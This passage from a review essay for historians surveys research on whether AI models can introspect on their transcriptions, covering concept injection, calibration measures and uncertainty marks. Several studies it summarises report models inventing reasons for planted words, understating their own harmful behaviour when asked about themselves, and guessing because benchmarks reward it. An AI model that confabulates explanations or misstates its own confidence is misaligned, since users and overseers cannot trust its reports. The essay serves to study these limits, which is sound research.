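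Metacognitive representation is the hardest criterion to demonstrate, and Lindsey offers only indirect evidence that any model meets it. Lindsey imagines a researcher stimulating neurons that make a model likely to say "love". Asked what it is thinking about, the model begins "I am thinking about" and the stimulation makes it add "love". The sentence is true, but the network had no representation of its own state until it finished the sentence. Similarly, an active internal feature for descenders could cause the word "descender" to appear in an explanation without the network having represented that the stroke affected its choice.

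Covering a stroke the model cites in its explanation can show whether the stroke affected the reading, but not whether the explanation came from the network's record of that effect or was a lucky guess. To find out, an experimenter has to control the network's internal state.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey does this with a method called concept injection. To find a vector for "bread", he gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", records the vector at one layer just before the response, and subtracts the average for other words. What remains roughly represents the concept. In a new conversation, a prompt explains that a researcher can inject thoughts into the model's network and will do so on some trials. While the model processes the question and writes its answer, software changes the vector for each token at that layer:

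*h*′ = *h* + *α* × *v*

Here *h* is the ordinary vector, *v* is the concept vector and *α* is the strength of the injection. The prompt text stays the same. The model has to report whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. A model that had already mentioned the concept could infer the injection from its own words. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, and Opus 4 did about as well. Neither model claimed to detect anything in 100 trials without an injection. Both models date from 2025, and Anthropic has since released much stronger ones.

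The injections didn't simply make the model answer yes. When Lindsey injected the same vectors before unrelated questions whose answer was no, Opus 4.1 didn't answer yes more often. Random vectors were also much less effective than concept vectors. At a higher strength, the model detected them in only 9 of 100 trials.

In one failed trial, the injected concept "ocean" appeared in the model's answer even though the model denied detecting it: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Even the successful answers contained details that nobody could verify, such as how intense the thought felt. Lindsey thinks the model may have made these up.

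In the prompt, Lindsey also told the model what to look for. When the question was only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", just 2 of 50 answers suggested the model had recognised the injected concept. A historian who asks "Why did you read this as 'Hopkins'?" doesn't tell the model what to look for either.

In another experiment, Lindsey injected a concept while models read an unrelated sentence. The models could often name the concept when asked which word they were thinking about, and could still repeat the sentence exactly when asked. A model would need a similar ability to report that it had expected "Hopkins" although the strokes looked more like "Hoskins".

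### Disowning a word

Lindsey's prefill experiment more closely resembles asking a model about an earlier reading. The experimenter asks the model to read a sentence and say which word comes to mind, then prefills the answer, writing a random word such as "bread" in the model's place. In the next turn, the experimenter asks whether the model meant to say that word or said it by accident. Opus 4.1 usually said it had not meant to.

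The model more often accepted the word as one it had intended if Lindsey had injected the concept "bread" while it read the sentence. Injecting an unrelated concept didn't have this effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the answer. The text was the same in every case, so the model must have drawn on states from before the word appeared rather than only rereading the conversation.

This is evidence against Sarkar's view that an explanation is separate from the process that produced the output. The keys and values stored before a word can influence what a model later reports about that word. But when Opus 4.1 accepted the planted word, it also invented a reason for it. In one case the reason was so strange that the model retreated from it. A model might therefore correctly report that "Hopkins" was its own reading but make up the explanation.

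A historian could try a version of Lindsey's experiment by changing "Hopkins" to "Hoskins" in the model's earlier answer and asking whether it meant to write that. If the mechanism works for handwriting, the model should say it didn't mean to write a name it had considered very unlikely. In the worked example, "Hoskins" had a probability of 41%, so the model might accept either name. But the image would still be in the conversation, so the model could reread the word, and its answer would be weaker evidence than in the original experiment.

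### Noticing a change and guessing what it was

Nobody outside Anthropic can inject vectors into Claude, so other researchers have repeated the experiment on models whose weights are public. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9% of trials but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none.

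"Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. Correct guesses occur because the injection itself makes the model more likely to talk about the concept.

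One experiment tested whether the same process detects an injected word and names it, by putting the word into the model's reply before asking the question. This raised Qwen's rate of correct names by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4 points. If the same process did both, the two rates should have moved together more closely.

Their other controls were less favourable to the models. At many layers, an injected model was as likely to report an injection into a different model as one into itself. In 29% of trials at one of the better settings, Qwen also claimed to feel as though it had hands. At the better settings, it still reported injections into itself more often than it gave any of these false answers, so some of the effect remains.

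Lederman and Mahowald compare this combination of real detection and invented content to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own behavior. Similarly, a transcription model might detect something odd about the faded third letter but, when the user asks for a reason, give the descender as a stock answer. A historian could then take the model's hesitation over the word seriously while ignoring its explanation.

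### Whether noticing an anomaly is introspection

Singh and colleagues doubt that even detecting an injection shows much. In Lindsey's design, the model's state is unusual exactly when someone has injected a vector, so a model that detects any irregularity will pass. They added a "gaslight" condition, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. This text pushes the model towards the concept without any injection.

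Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B both passed the ordinary test, with very few false reports on unaltered trials, but they often classified the gaslight trials as injections. Because the models may have had no better answer available, Singh and colleagues also let them choose between an altered prompt, an altered internal state and no change. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose the altered internal state, while Qwen tended to answer that nothing had changed.

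This failure matters to historians because a model that can't tell an injected vector from an instruction in the prompt may also be unable to tell whether a pen stroke or a catalogue entry influenced its transcription. However, the study didn't test Claude or handwriting, and Singh and colleagues accept that training could probably teach models to make the distinction.

They also argue that passing their harder test wouldn't prove introspection in the strong sense. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeds a certain length would detect many injections, but nobody would say it monitors its own states.

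In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that detecting an anomaly can count as introspection. Under Lindsey's criteria, they say, detecting an internal change is introspective access if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change into words. The dispute is partly about definitions, since Singh and colleagues are arguing against a stronger claim. But Zou and colleagues also changed the task so that a general sense of irregularity would not be enough to succeed.

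The researchers' prompt lists ten labelled tokens. They inject a concept at one of them or at none, and the model has to give the label of the affected token or answer "none". Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. On average, three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters found the right token in 44% to 66% of trials. These rates are inflated because the researchers used only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. Llama-3.1-8B also reported a position in 37% of trials without an injection. Still, the models could evidently report both that a change had occurred and where.

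### The parts of the network involved

Two studies have traced how an injected vector leads to a report. One of them, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), examined Gemma3-27B and found "gate features" that promote the answer "no" by default. An injected concept activates a very large number of weaker features, called "evidence carriers", which suppress the gates so that the model can answer "yes". When the researchers set the gates back to their usual values during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The rate at which the model correctly named the concept when made to guess fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's view that detecting and naming are largely separate.

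The default "no" comes from the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Before that training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. Another model, OLMo, became able to tell the difference after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

Training also hides some of the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the internal direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. A model's claim that it can't know anything about its internal states is therefore weak evidence too, since the claim may be a habit from training.

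Zou and colleagues traced these reports to a different part of the network. They found a set of 32 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, that influence whether the model reports a position at all. One or two "router heads" in a later layer help select which position it reports. In one test, they copied the outputs of the 32 heads from an injection at one token and the outputs of the router heads from an injection at a second token. The model named the second token in 38% to 40% of trials and the first in 3% to 5%.

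Macar and colleagues found that removing whole attention layers made little difference to detection, which depended on the parts of the network that process each token separately. Zou and colleagues object that this account relies on transcoders, which are separately trained approximations of those parts, and on another model's judgment of the answers. Differences between the tasks may explain more of the disagreement. In Lindsey's procedure, which Macar and colleagues followed, the injection continues while the model answers, so the altered vector is already present where the answer forms. In Zou and colleagues' task, the information has to travel from an earlier token, which requires attention. A question about "Hopkins" is more like Zou and colleagues' task, because the relevant states belong to a token far back in the transcription.

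Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports a much more negative result. He altered internal vectors, attention heads and other components in eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, then asked the models whether their computation had changed. Without training for this task, the models' answers distinguished a randomly chosen altered run from a randomly chosen unaltered one with a probability of about 0.5007, where chance is 0.5. The internal vectors of two of the models did contain information about the change, since a simple classifier trained on them detected it with 75.0% and 95.8% accuracy. A model trained to report the changes did so almost perfectly.

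Zou and colleagues tested models of similar size and got far better results. They tuned the layer and strength for each model, selected the concepts, and asked the models for a position. Ferrara mainly asked yes-or-no questions, and one of his models gave the same answer on every trial he could score. The form of the question probably explains some of the gap, but no experiment has compared the two methods directly.

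The position of an injected vector may also be unusually easy to report. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected a vector into OLMo 3 32B's processing of one of nine sentences. Early in the model's training, a simple classifier could identify the altered sentence in 98.3% of trials, while the model's own answers were no better than chance. At the end of basic training, the classifier reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The classifier could also find strong injections in networks with random weights. If an injected vector is this easy to detect, the model could report its location without any wider access to its computation. The model's score fell to 37.7% when the researchers injected the vector a few layers later.

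### Whether models know themselves better than others do

If a model can use its own internal states, it should explain itself better than another model can explain it. Researchers call this advantage privileged access. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* by training two models to explain Qwen3-8B.

In one task, Qwen3-8B answered a multiple-choice question that included a hint, and the explaining model had to predict whether Qwen's answer would change without the hint, and to what. In the other task, the explaining model had to predict the effect of replacing some of Qwen's internal vectors with those from a different sentence. The table gives the share of explanations that were entirely correct.

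| Model explaining Qwen3-8B | Removing a hint | Replacing internal vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The hint task is the closest of these experiments to the historian's question, "Would you still read 'Hopkins' if I hadn't mentioned the Hopkins family papers?", which has the same form. After training, Qwen was good at such questions and clearly better than Llama. But ordinary users talk to models without this training, and before it Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had made about half of the answers depend on the hint.

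The advantage may come from similarity more than from being the same model. Li and colleagues trained several models to describe the internal features of Llama-3.1-8B. Its close relative Llama-3-8B did as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did slightly worse, even after extra training to match its internal vectors to the smaller model's. Li and colleagues also warn that in high-stakes work, people must always check such explanations with more rigorous methods.

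Untrained models are much worse at predicting their own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict how they would behave in nine sets of tests, for example how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04, rising to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test questions. A model's answers to the same question about "capable AI agents in general" predicted its own behaviour at least as well (0.28), and other models' answers about themselves predicted it better still (0.35). The one clear effect of asking a model about itself was that it gave lower estimates of its harmful behaviour.

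These results don't contradict the experiments with injected vectors, since predicting a habit across many situations is different from reporting a present state. They are also consistent with the small advantage Mayne and colleagues found when models explained answers they had just given. But they suggest that if an archivist asks a model which words it tends to misread, the answer will mostly describe AI transcription in general.

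Records of past behaviour are more useful, though the model they describe doesn't make the best use of them. When Blandfort and Pawar gave each model its own measured results from other test conditions, the correlation was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for a separate model given the same results. An archive would therefore probably learn more from a log of corrected transcriptions than from the model's description of its weaknesses.

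### Training reports to follow behaviour

Training a model to explain itself can also change how it behaves, so its explanations may describe its old behaviour. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that the explanations can match the new behaviour instead. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original answers, while a second part of the training discouraged the answers from changing. Some answers changed anyway. Where the old and new behaviour conflicted, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour in 79% of cases for questions with hints, 82% for moral judgments and 63% for refusals.

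The explanations could follow the model's decisions when the part that held the answers steady was included, even though the labels were fixed, as they also were in Cheah and colleagues' training. Without that part, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

Guo and colleagues then copied internal vectors between pairs of questions with the same hint. When this shifted the model's answer, its explanation tended to shift too, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the steadying part. The same internal states seem to influence both the answer and the explanation. The team claims only that the explanations match the model's behaviour, not that the model has full access to its own computation.

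In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) show that accurate reports can appear without any training on reports. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictitious characters. Gregor Samsa, for example, chooses washing machines according to hidden weights for features such as noise and price. In separate conversations, they asked the model to state the weights. Early in training, the model's choices already followed the hidden weights closely, with a correlation of 0.82, but its stated weights matched its choices only weakly (0.25). Later, its choices correlated with the hidden weights at 0.92, and its stated weights correlated with its choices at 0.83.

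The later version stored the preferences about five or six layers earlier in the network. In a smaller model, confining the training to the first 10, 15 or 20 of 40 layers also made the reports more accurate. These results fit the limit that a transformer's design puts on explaining choices made in the last layers.

Atkinson and colleagues also compared the parts of the network that mattered for choosing with those that mattered for reporting. On a scale where 1 means identical, the overlap was 0.34 in models with accurate reports and 0.08 in the others. Researchers could in principle use such a measure to identify untrustworthy explanations without reading them. However, the study tested only reports of fixed preferences learned over many examples, while a historian wants to know why a model chose a particular word.

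### From an injected concept to a stroke of ink

An injected concept is a strong, foreign signal, and the usual prompt includes a warning that one may be present. In an ordinary transcription, the stroke below the line and the familiarity of "Hopkins" are both normal parts of the computation, so a mechanism that detects anomalies may not detect either. Naming an active concept also doesn't show how much that concept contributed to the choice of a word.

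An experiment on handwriting would need to control what causes the model's reading and check whether its explanation changes accordingly. Researchers could find the difference between the model's internal representations of this writer's "p" and long "s", and add it at varying strengths to the representations of the patches that show the third letter. If the altered patches favoured neither letter, the language prior of 10 to 1 would decide the reading, and an accurate explanation would cite the familiar name. If they favoured a "p" by 7 to 1, the odds would rise to 70 to 1, and the explanation should also mention the stroke. A stock explanation would cite the descender at every strength.

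Li and colleagues' method suggests a way to train for this. Researchers could cover strokes or remove catalogue entries on thousands of pages, record which readings change, and train the model to predict the changes. They would have to test the model on pages and kinds of influence it hadn't trained on, since Cheah and colleagues found that learning to disclose one kind of influence did little to improve disclosure of another.

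## How models state confidence and how accurate it is

A historian who can't rely on a model's reasons for transcribing a word as "Hopkins" can still ask how sure it is, and the model will usually give a number, such as 90%. Researchers can test these numbers more easily than explanations, because doing so requires only the correct readings, not a record of what happened inside the network.

### Calibration error and AUROC

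A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that of the readings it gives 80%, 80% are right. Researchers usually measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the readings into groups by confidence, typically ten equal ranges between 0 and 100%, and calculate

ECE = Σ (group's share of all readings) × |mean confidence − accuracy|, over every group

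Suppose that a model states its confidence in ten doubtful surnames:

| Stated confidence | Readings | Right | Accuracy | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0.10 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the confidence numbers, not their size. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right reading has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The six right surnames and four wrong ones form 24 pairs. The right name has higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right reading ranks above every wrong one.

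A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it had given all ten names 60%, its ECE would be 0, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and the historian could not tell from the numbers which four names to check. If it had given the right names 99% and the wrong ones 98%, its AUROC would be 1 and its ECE about 0.39. The historian could then find every error by starting with the lowest numbers, but would expect far too few errors.

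*Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) tested a small vision-language model that came close to the all-60% case. The model was right about 90% of the time and gave a confidence of roughly 90% almost every time, so its stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.011 but an AUROC of 0.56. AUROC is therefore the more informative measure for deciding which words to check.

### An assessment stored after the answer

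A model could work out its confidence only when asked, or it could assess each answer on finishing it and retrieve that assessment later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, looked inside Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to find out which it does. They gave it a trivia question together with its own earlier answer, then asked it to choose a confidence level such as "almost certain". The two tokens that mattered most were the line break straight after the answer and the colon straight before the confidence level. When the network processes the line break, it has no access to the later request for confidence.

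A steering experiment used the direction in which the network's vectors differ between high-confidence and low-confidence answers, adding it to the vector at a single token, much as in concept injection. Steering the line break towards high confidence raised the stated confidence, and steering it towards low confidence lowered it. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. Steering the colon had the strongest effect in layers 30 to 35, as one would expect if the assessment forms at the line break and moves to the colon later. Steering the token after the line break had no effect.

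One patching experiment replaced the answer's vectors with an average of other answers' vectors, so that Gemma had no specific answer to assess. Its confidence dropped to the lowest level. Putting back the original vector at the line break alone restored part of the confidence, and putting it back at the colon restored nearly all of it.

The team swapped line-break vectors between questions to rule out the possibility that the line break carries only the content of the answer, from which the network computes its confidence later. When a high-confidence question received the vector from a low-confidence one, Gemma's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions with the same confidence had neither effect.

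Finally, Kumaran and colleagues stopped the colon from attending to other parts of the text. Hiding the question and answer from it changed about 10% of the stated confidences, no more than hiding an irrelevant token did. Hiding the line break changed up to 21%, but only with a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. With the longer prompt it made no difference, perhaps because the information also travelled through the hundred or so tokens between the line break and the colon. They therefore describe storage and retrieval as the main route to a stated confidence, but not the only one.

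These results count against the view that a model invents its confidence on request, but the confidence it states is still not very accurate. Gemma's ECE was 0.12 and its AUROC was 0.71, similar to those of the ten surnames.

The stored assessment also contains more than token probabilities. Six measures of the answer's token probability together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while the vector at the line break explained 38%. Steering the token before the answer, whose vector determines the odds of the first word, had no effect on stated confidence. In the worked example, a model that prints "Hopkins" with 59% probability would report something closer to a judgment of how well "Hopkins" fits, which wouldn't necessarily be 59%. But average token probability alone predicted right answers slightly better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75.

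The network also assesses whatever answer is in the text. The researchers had pasted Gemma's answers from an earlier run into the prompt, and the network assessed those. If the random draw had picked "Hoskins", the network would have assessed that instead.

The team found the same pattern in two other models, including one that reasons before answering, and with math and exam questions. All these tasks had short answers and no images. A transcribed page has hundreds of words and no line break after each surname, so it is unclear whether a model stores a separate assessment of "Hopkins" that it can retrieve at the end of the page.

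### Stated confidence and token probability in image tasks

Many commercial services don't reveal token probabilities, but anyone can calculate them for a model with public weights. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compares these probabilities with stated confidence on 100 photographs of food, where the model had to pick the right dish from four options. Ferdous also degraded the photographs in six ways, such as compression, blur and low light, each at three strengths.

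Qwen2-VL-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, stated an average confidence between 87% and 90% under every condition. These numbers mostly had an AUROC near 0.5, whereas average token probability mostly had one between 0.92 and 0.99. On the darkest photographs, the model got only 22% right, slightly worse than guessing, but still stated 87% confidence on average. Token probability barely changed either, and its AUROC there was 0.62. A second small model, SmolVLM, hardly ever gave a confidence number.

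Some of these scores depend on very few errors. Qwen2-VL got only one of the 100 undamaged photographs wrong, so its AUROCs for them (0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for token probability) depend on that one mistake. On the darkest photographs, where it made 78 mistakes, stated confidence scored 0.68, no worse than token probability.

In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous used the same kinds of damage to test the effect of model size. The table gives averages over all conditions. "4-bit" means each of the model's parameters takes up four bits, which saves memory.

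| Model | Accuracy | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 90.4% | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, 4-bit | 88.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 4-bit | 93.5% | 0.69 | 0.98 |

Between the two 4-bit models, size improved token probability much more than stated confidence. The larger model always gave a number when asked, while the smaller one did so 64% of the time, but in 8 of the 19 conditions the larger model's number was close to useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The two studies also report different results for the dark photographs. The uncompressed 2B model got 60% of them right in the later study and 22% in the earlier one, though both describe the same selection of photographs and the same damage. The prompt or the scoring probably accounts for part of the earlier low score.

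Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, found that stated confidence and token probability often diverge in other models too, including GPT-4o, and that combining them gave better calibration than either alone. For handwriting, the evidence on token probability is mixed. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.97, but in *Digitizing Nepal's Written Heritage* (2025) a similar signal identified only 26% of the errors.

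### Current models and details they can't see

The Qwen2-VL models are small and old. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) tested seven current models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol. They first printed random five-character codes at different sizes and asked the models to read them. When a code was far too small to read, the models rarely claimed to have read it. Sonnet and Sol reported high confidence for 98% of these codes, but each time they also said the code was unreadable, and their confidence referred to that judgment. A historian who asks a model for a confidence number should therefore specify that it means the chance that the reading is correct.

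The models did less well with photographs. Vohra and Xu asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small details, and one of the options was that the image didn't show enough to tell. They looked at questions that a model got wrong from the whole photograph but right from enlarged sections of it. In most of these cases, the whole photograph had presumably lost the detail. The two Claude models and the two Gemini models each said they couldn't tell in about half of their cases. In the rest, the Gemini models were always at least 70% confident in their wrong answer. Such confident errors made up 43% to 48% of all cases for the Gemini models and 5% to 9% for the Claude models.

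Vohra and Xu suspect that the question format explains much of the difference between codes and photographs, because a multiple-choice question always offers a plausible guess. A faded surname in an otherwise legible letter seems closer to the photographs, since a model can guess "Hopkins" from its language prior but has no basis for guessing the next character of a random code.

Online services also shrink large images before the model receives them. Newer Claude models get at most 2,576 pixels on the longer side, so the faint trace below the third letter could disappear from a large scan. Cropping the image to a few lines before asking avoids this problem.

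Stated confidence has also worked fairly well on documents. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.845 for Claude Sonnet 5's confidence in the details it extracted from receipts. Only 49% of those details were right. The model worked from text that another program had already recognised, so the score does not measure how reliable its confidence is when it reads an image.

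### The effect of the prompt

Whether token probability beats stated confidence depends partly on the prompt used to measure token probability. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open text models on four sets of questions and recalculated each answer's token probability after different prompts. Token probability had an average AUROC of 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers and 0.568 after the bare question. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the choice of prompt clearly reversed which measure was better.

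Ferdous recorded the probabilities while the models were answering, which matches the condition that favours token probability. Recording them then is also the natural choice for transcription, where software can save them as the model writes.

Kim and Kang also had the models rate answers that someone else had supplied. The models stated nearly the same confidence in a correct answer as in a plausible wrong answer to the same question, and their confidence changed when the correct answer was written differently. This suggests that stated confidence partly reflects how hard the question looks. A historian who asks about "Hopkins" in one conversation and "Hoskins" in another might then get similar numbers for both. If both were low, the historian would know that the name needs checking, but not which name is right.

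*Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues, 2026) tested MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3, on classifying 10,004 small images of bowel tissue. MedGemma gave the same confidence for 96% of them, and the AUROC of its confidence scores was 0.499, about chance level. On 7,180 images from other patients, the AUROC was 0.528. Gemma 3 reached 0.70 with the same prompt. Neither model was accurate enough for clinical use.

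When Sinhal and colleagues reorganised the prompt into step-by-step rules, MedGemma's confidence became about as useful as Gemma 3's for choosing which images to send to a specialist. They had picked the original prompt for its accuracy and looked at confidence only later. An archive that picks the prompt with the lowest CER could likewise miss one that gives more useful confidence.

### "[?]" and "[illegible]" as stated confidence

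A model that writes "[Hopkins?]" or "[illegible]" is also stating its confidence, on a scale with only two or three levels. Where the prompt tells it to put the question mark might matter. In *AI Approaches to Handwriting Transcription*, a student project at Carleton, one prompt tells Gemini to write "[?text]" for an uncertain word, and another tells it to write its best guess followed by "[?]". With the first format, the model has to mark the word as uncertain before writing it, while the second lets it use any assessment that forms after the word, as Gemma's did after its answers. The students didn't score the uncertainty marks, and no one appears to have compared the two formats.

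A missing "[?]" is weak evidence that the model is certain of a word. In greedy decoding, a model writes "[?]" only if that is the most probable next token. Suppose it gives "Hopkins" a 41% chance of being wrong, but has learned from transcriptions in which that mark is rare. It might then give "[?]" a probability of 10% and continue with the next word.

Models also fail to use the marks when they can't read anything. Most models in the Uruguayan test wrote plausible words where the prompt required "[ilegible]". Semnani and colleagues describe an 18th-century Dutch letter that a model recognised as a letter but couldn't read. The model's transcription included "Dit is een brief" ("This is a letter").

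Claude Sonnet 5 showed better judgment in the Urdu study when it refused to transcribe the five hardest-looking lines. The prompt had asked only for the transcription, and Claude refused again when Yaqoob and colleagues retried the lines. But those five lines were only 0.2% of the total, so a historian who trusted every line Claude transcribed would have missed almost all of its errors.

In *Seeing is Believing?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) test this skill with KIE-HVQA, a set of 400 questions about identity cards, receipts and similar documents in which the researchers blurred or covered some characters. A model should copy the clear characters, include those that a person could still make out, and leave a blank for the rest. For example, if the "t" and "i" in "Beautiful" are completely hidden, it should leave them out even though the word is obvious. GPT-4o scored an average of 30.2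 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35.0. A 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained for the task scored 58.1.

These scores measure how closely the output resembles the correct string, not how often a model leaves a blank in the right place. GPT-4o scored lower on the clear characters (22.8) than on the unclear ones (36.1). GPT-4o reads clear print well in other tests, so the unfamiliar answer format probably lowered its score. All the commercial models tested are also at least a year and a half old.

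*A machine-readable catalogue of the Tsiolkovsky papers* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) comes closest to measuring the use of "[?]" on real handwriting. Beskorovainyi had models transcribe all 51,008 scans of the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's papers and mark uncertain readings, which produced 299,939 marks, or about six per scan. Handwritten pages had 3.9 marks per 100 words and typed pages had 0.5, so the marks reflect how hard a page is to read. The marks also helped Beskorovainyi find pages that other software had wrongly labelled as typed or handwritten.

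There were far fewer marks than errors, though. For 55 handwritten pages, Beskorovainyi could compare the transcription with a published edition, and a median of 34% of words matched. If 66 words in 100 are wrong and there are about 4 marks per 100 words, each covering one word, the marks can cover at most 6% of the errors. The editions use modern spelling, which exaggerates the number of errors. In one article, ignoring spelling differences raised the share of matching words from 47.5% to 73.7%. Even at that higher match rate, with about 26 errors per 100 words, the marks would cover at most 15% of the errors.

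This calculation doesn't show whether the marked words were wrong, and no published study seems to have checked this for handwriting. A researcher would need to take pages with a correct transcription and measure both the share of marked words that are wrong and the share of wrong words that are marked. If most marked words are wrong but few wrong words are marked, a historian can trust the marks as warnings but still has to check the unmarked words.

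### Why guessing pays

Models may avoid such marks because developers reward them for guessing, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has any chance *p* of being right, a guess earns *p* points on average, while admitting doubt earns zero. A model tuned to do well on such tests will learn to guess, as students do on exams that don't penalize wrong answers.

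They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. A model that is 59% sure of "Hopkins" would lose 0.64 points on average by writing it, so it should admit that it can't tell. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer costs one point, and writing "Hopkins" would gain 0.18 points on average.

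Guessing also gives a lower character error rate than marking doubt. "Hopkins" and "Hoskins" differ by one character, so printing "Hopkins" results in 0.41 edits on average. Writing "Hopkins[?]" adds three edits whether or not the name is right, and "[illegible]" results in ten. If the researcher deletes these marks before scoring, "[illegible]" still leaves seven characters missing. Anyone who chooses a model or a prompt by character error rate alone is therefore likely to choose one that marks doubt less often.

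Invented text can get a worse CER than blank output. One model that Yaqoob and colleagues excluded from their ranking wrote fluent Urdu unrelated to the handwriting and had a CER of 106%, while blank output would have scored 100%. But most doubtful readings share many letters with the correct word, and for those a guess nearly always scores better than a blank. Vohra and Xu's test also marked models wrong for admitting that the image didn't show enough.

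The argument shows what the scoring rewards, but not how strongly the scoring has shaped any particular model. Claude and Gemini said they couldn't tell in about half of Vohra and Xu's cases, although they got no credit for it. There is some evidence from He and colleagues that rewards matter. When they rewarded their model only for clear characters during training, it scored 44.2 on the unclear ones, compared with 61.3 when the reward covered both kinds and the final answer. A transcription prompt could state a penalty for wrong readings in the way Kalai and colleagues suggest, but whether this would lead a model to put "[?]" in the right places is untested.

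## Estimating transcription uncertainty without asking the model

Without asking the model anything, historians can look for doubtful words that it hasn't marked. They can have it transcribe the page again to see what changes, use the probabilities it calculated while writing, or compare its text with another program's. These methods produce a score for a word, a line or a whole page.

### Transcribing the page several times

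Sampling agreement is the share of repeated transcriptions of a page that give the same reading at the same place. In September 2026, Mattingly released a small app that measures it in four steps:

1. The model transcribes the page several times with sampling on. The defaults are five runs and a temperature of 0.7.
2. The app compares every run with every other and picks the one that differs least from the rest as the reference.
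3. It lines up the other runs with the reference, character by character.
4. It scores each word in the reference by the share of runs that have exactly that word at that spot, and flags words below 50%.

The reference is the most typical run, which doesn't make it the most accurate.

Mattingly tried the app on a page from a late-tenth-century Gospel book in Caroline minuscule, a clear, rounded book hand. The model was very small (0.8 billion parameters), but its training included about 33,000 pages of medieval manuscripts. Mean word agreement over five runs was 89%. All five runs agreed on 71 of the 96 words, and 11 words scored below 50%. One of these was "Dñe.", short for "Domine" ("Lord"), which scored 20% because none of the other four runs matched the reference.

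These figures measure agreement between runs rather than accuracy. The 11 flagged words would have to be checked against the manuscript to find out how many are misreadings, and some may only be differences of convention. Mattingly puts the model's CER at about 12% on pages outside its training data and says most of the remaining errors concern matters such as word division. On the Gospel page, pairs of runs differed in only 3% to 6% of their characters, so if the CER there was anywhere near 12%, the runs must have shared most of their errors. The CER on that page may have been lower, since the model had seen a great deal of this script.

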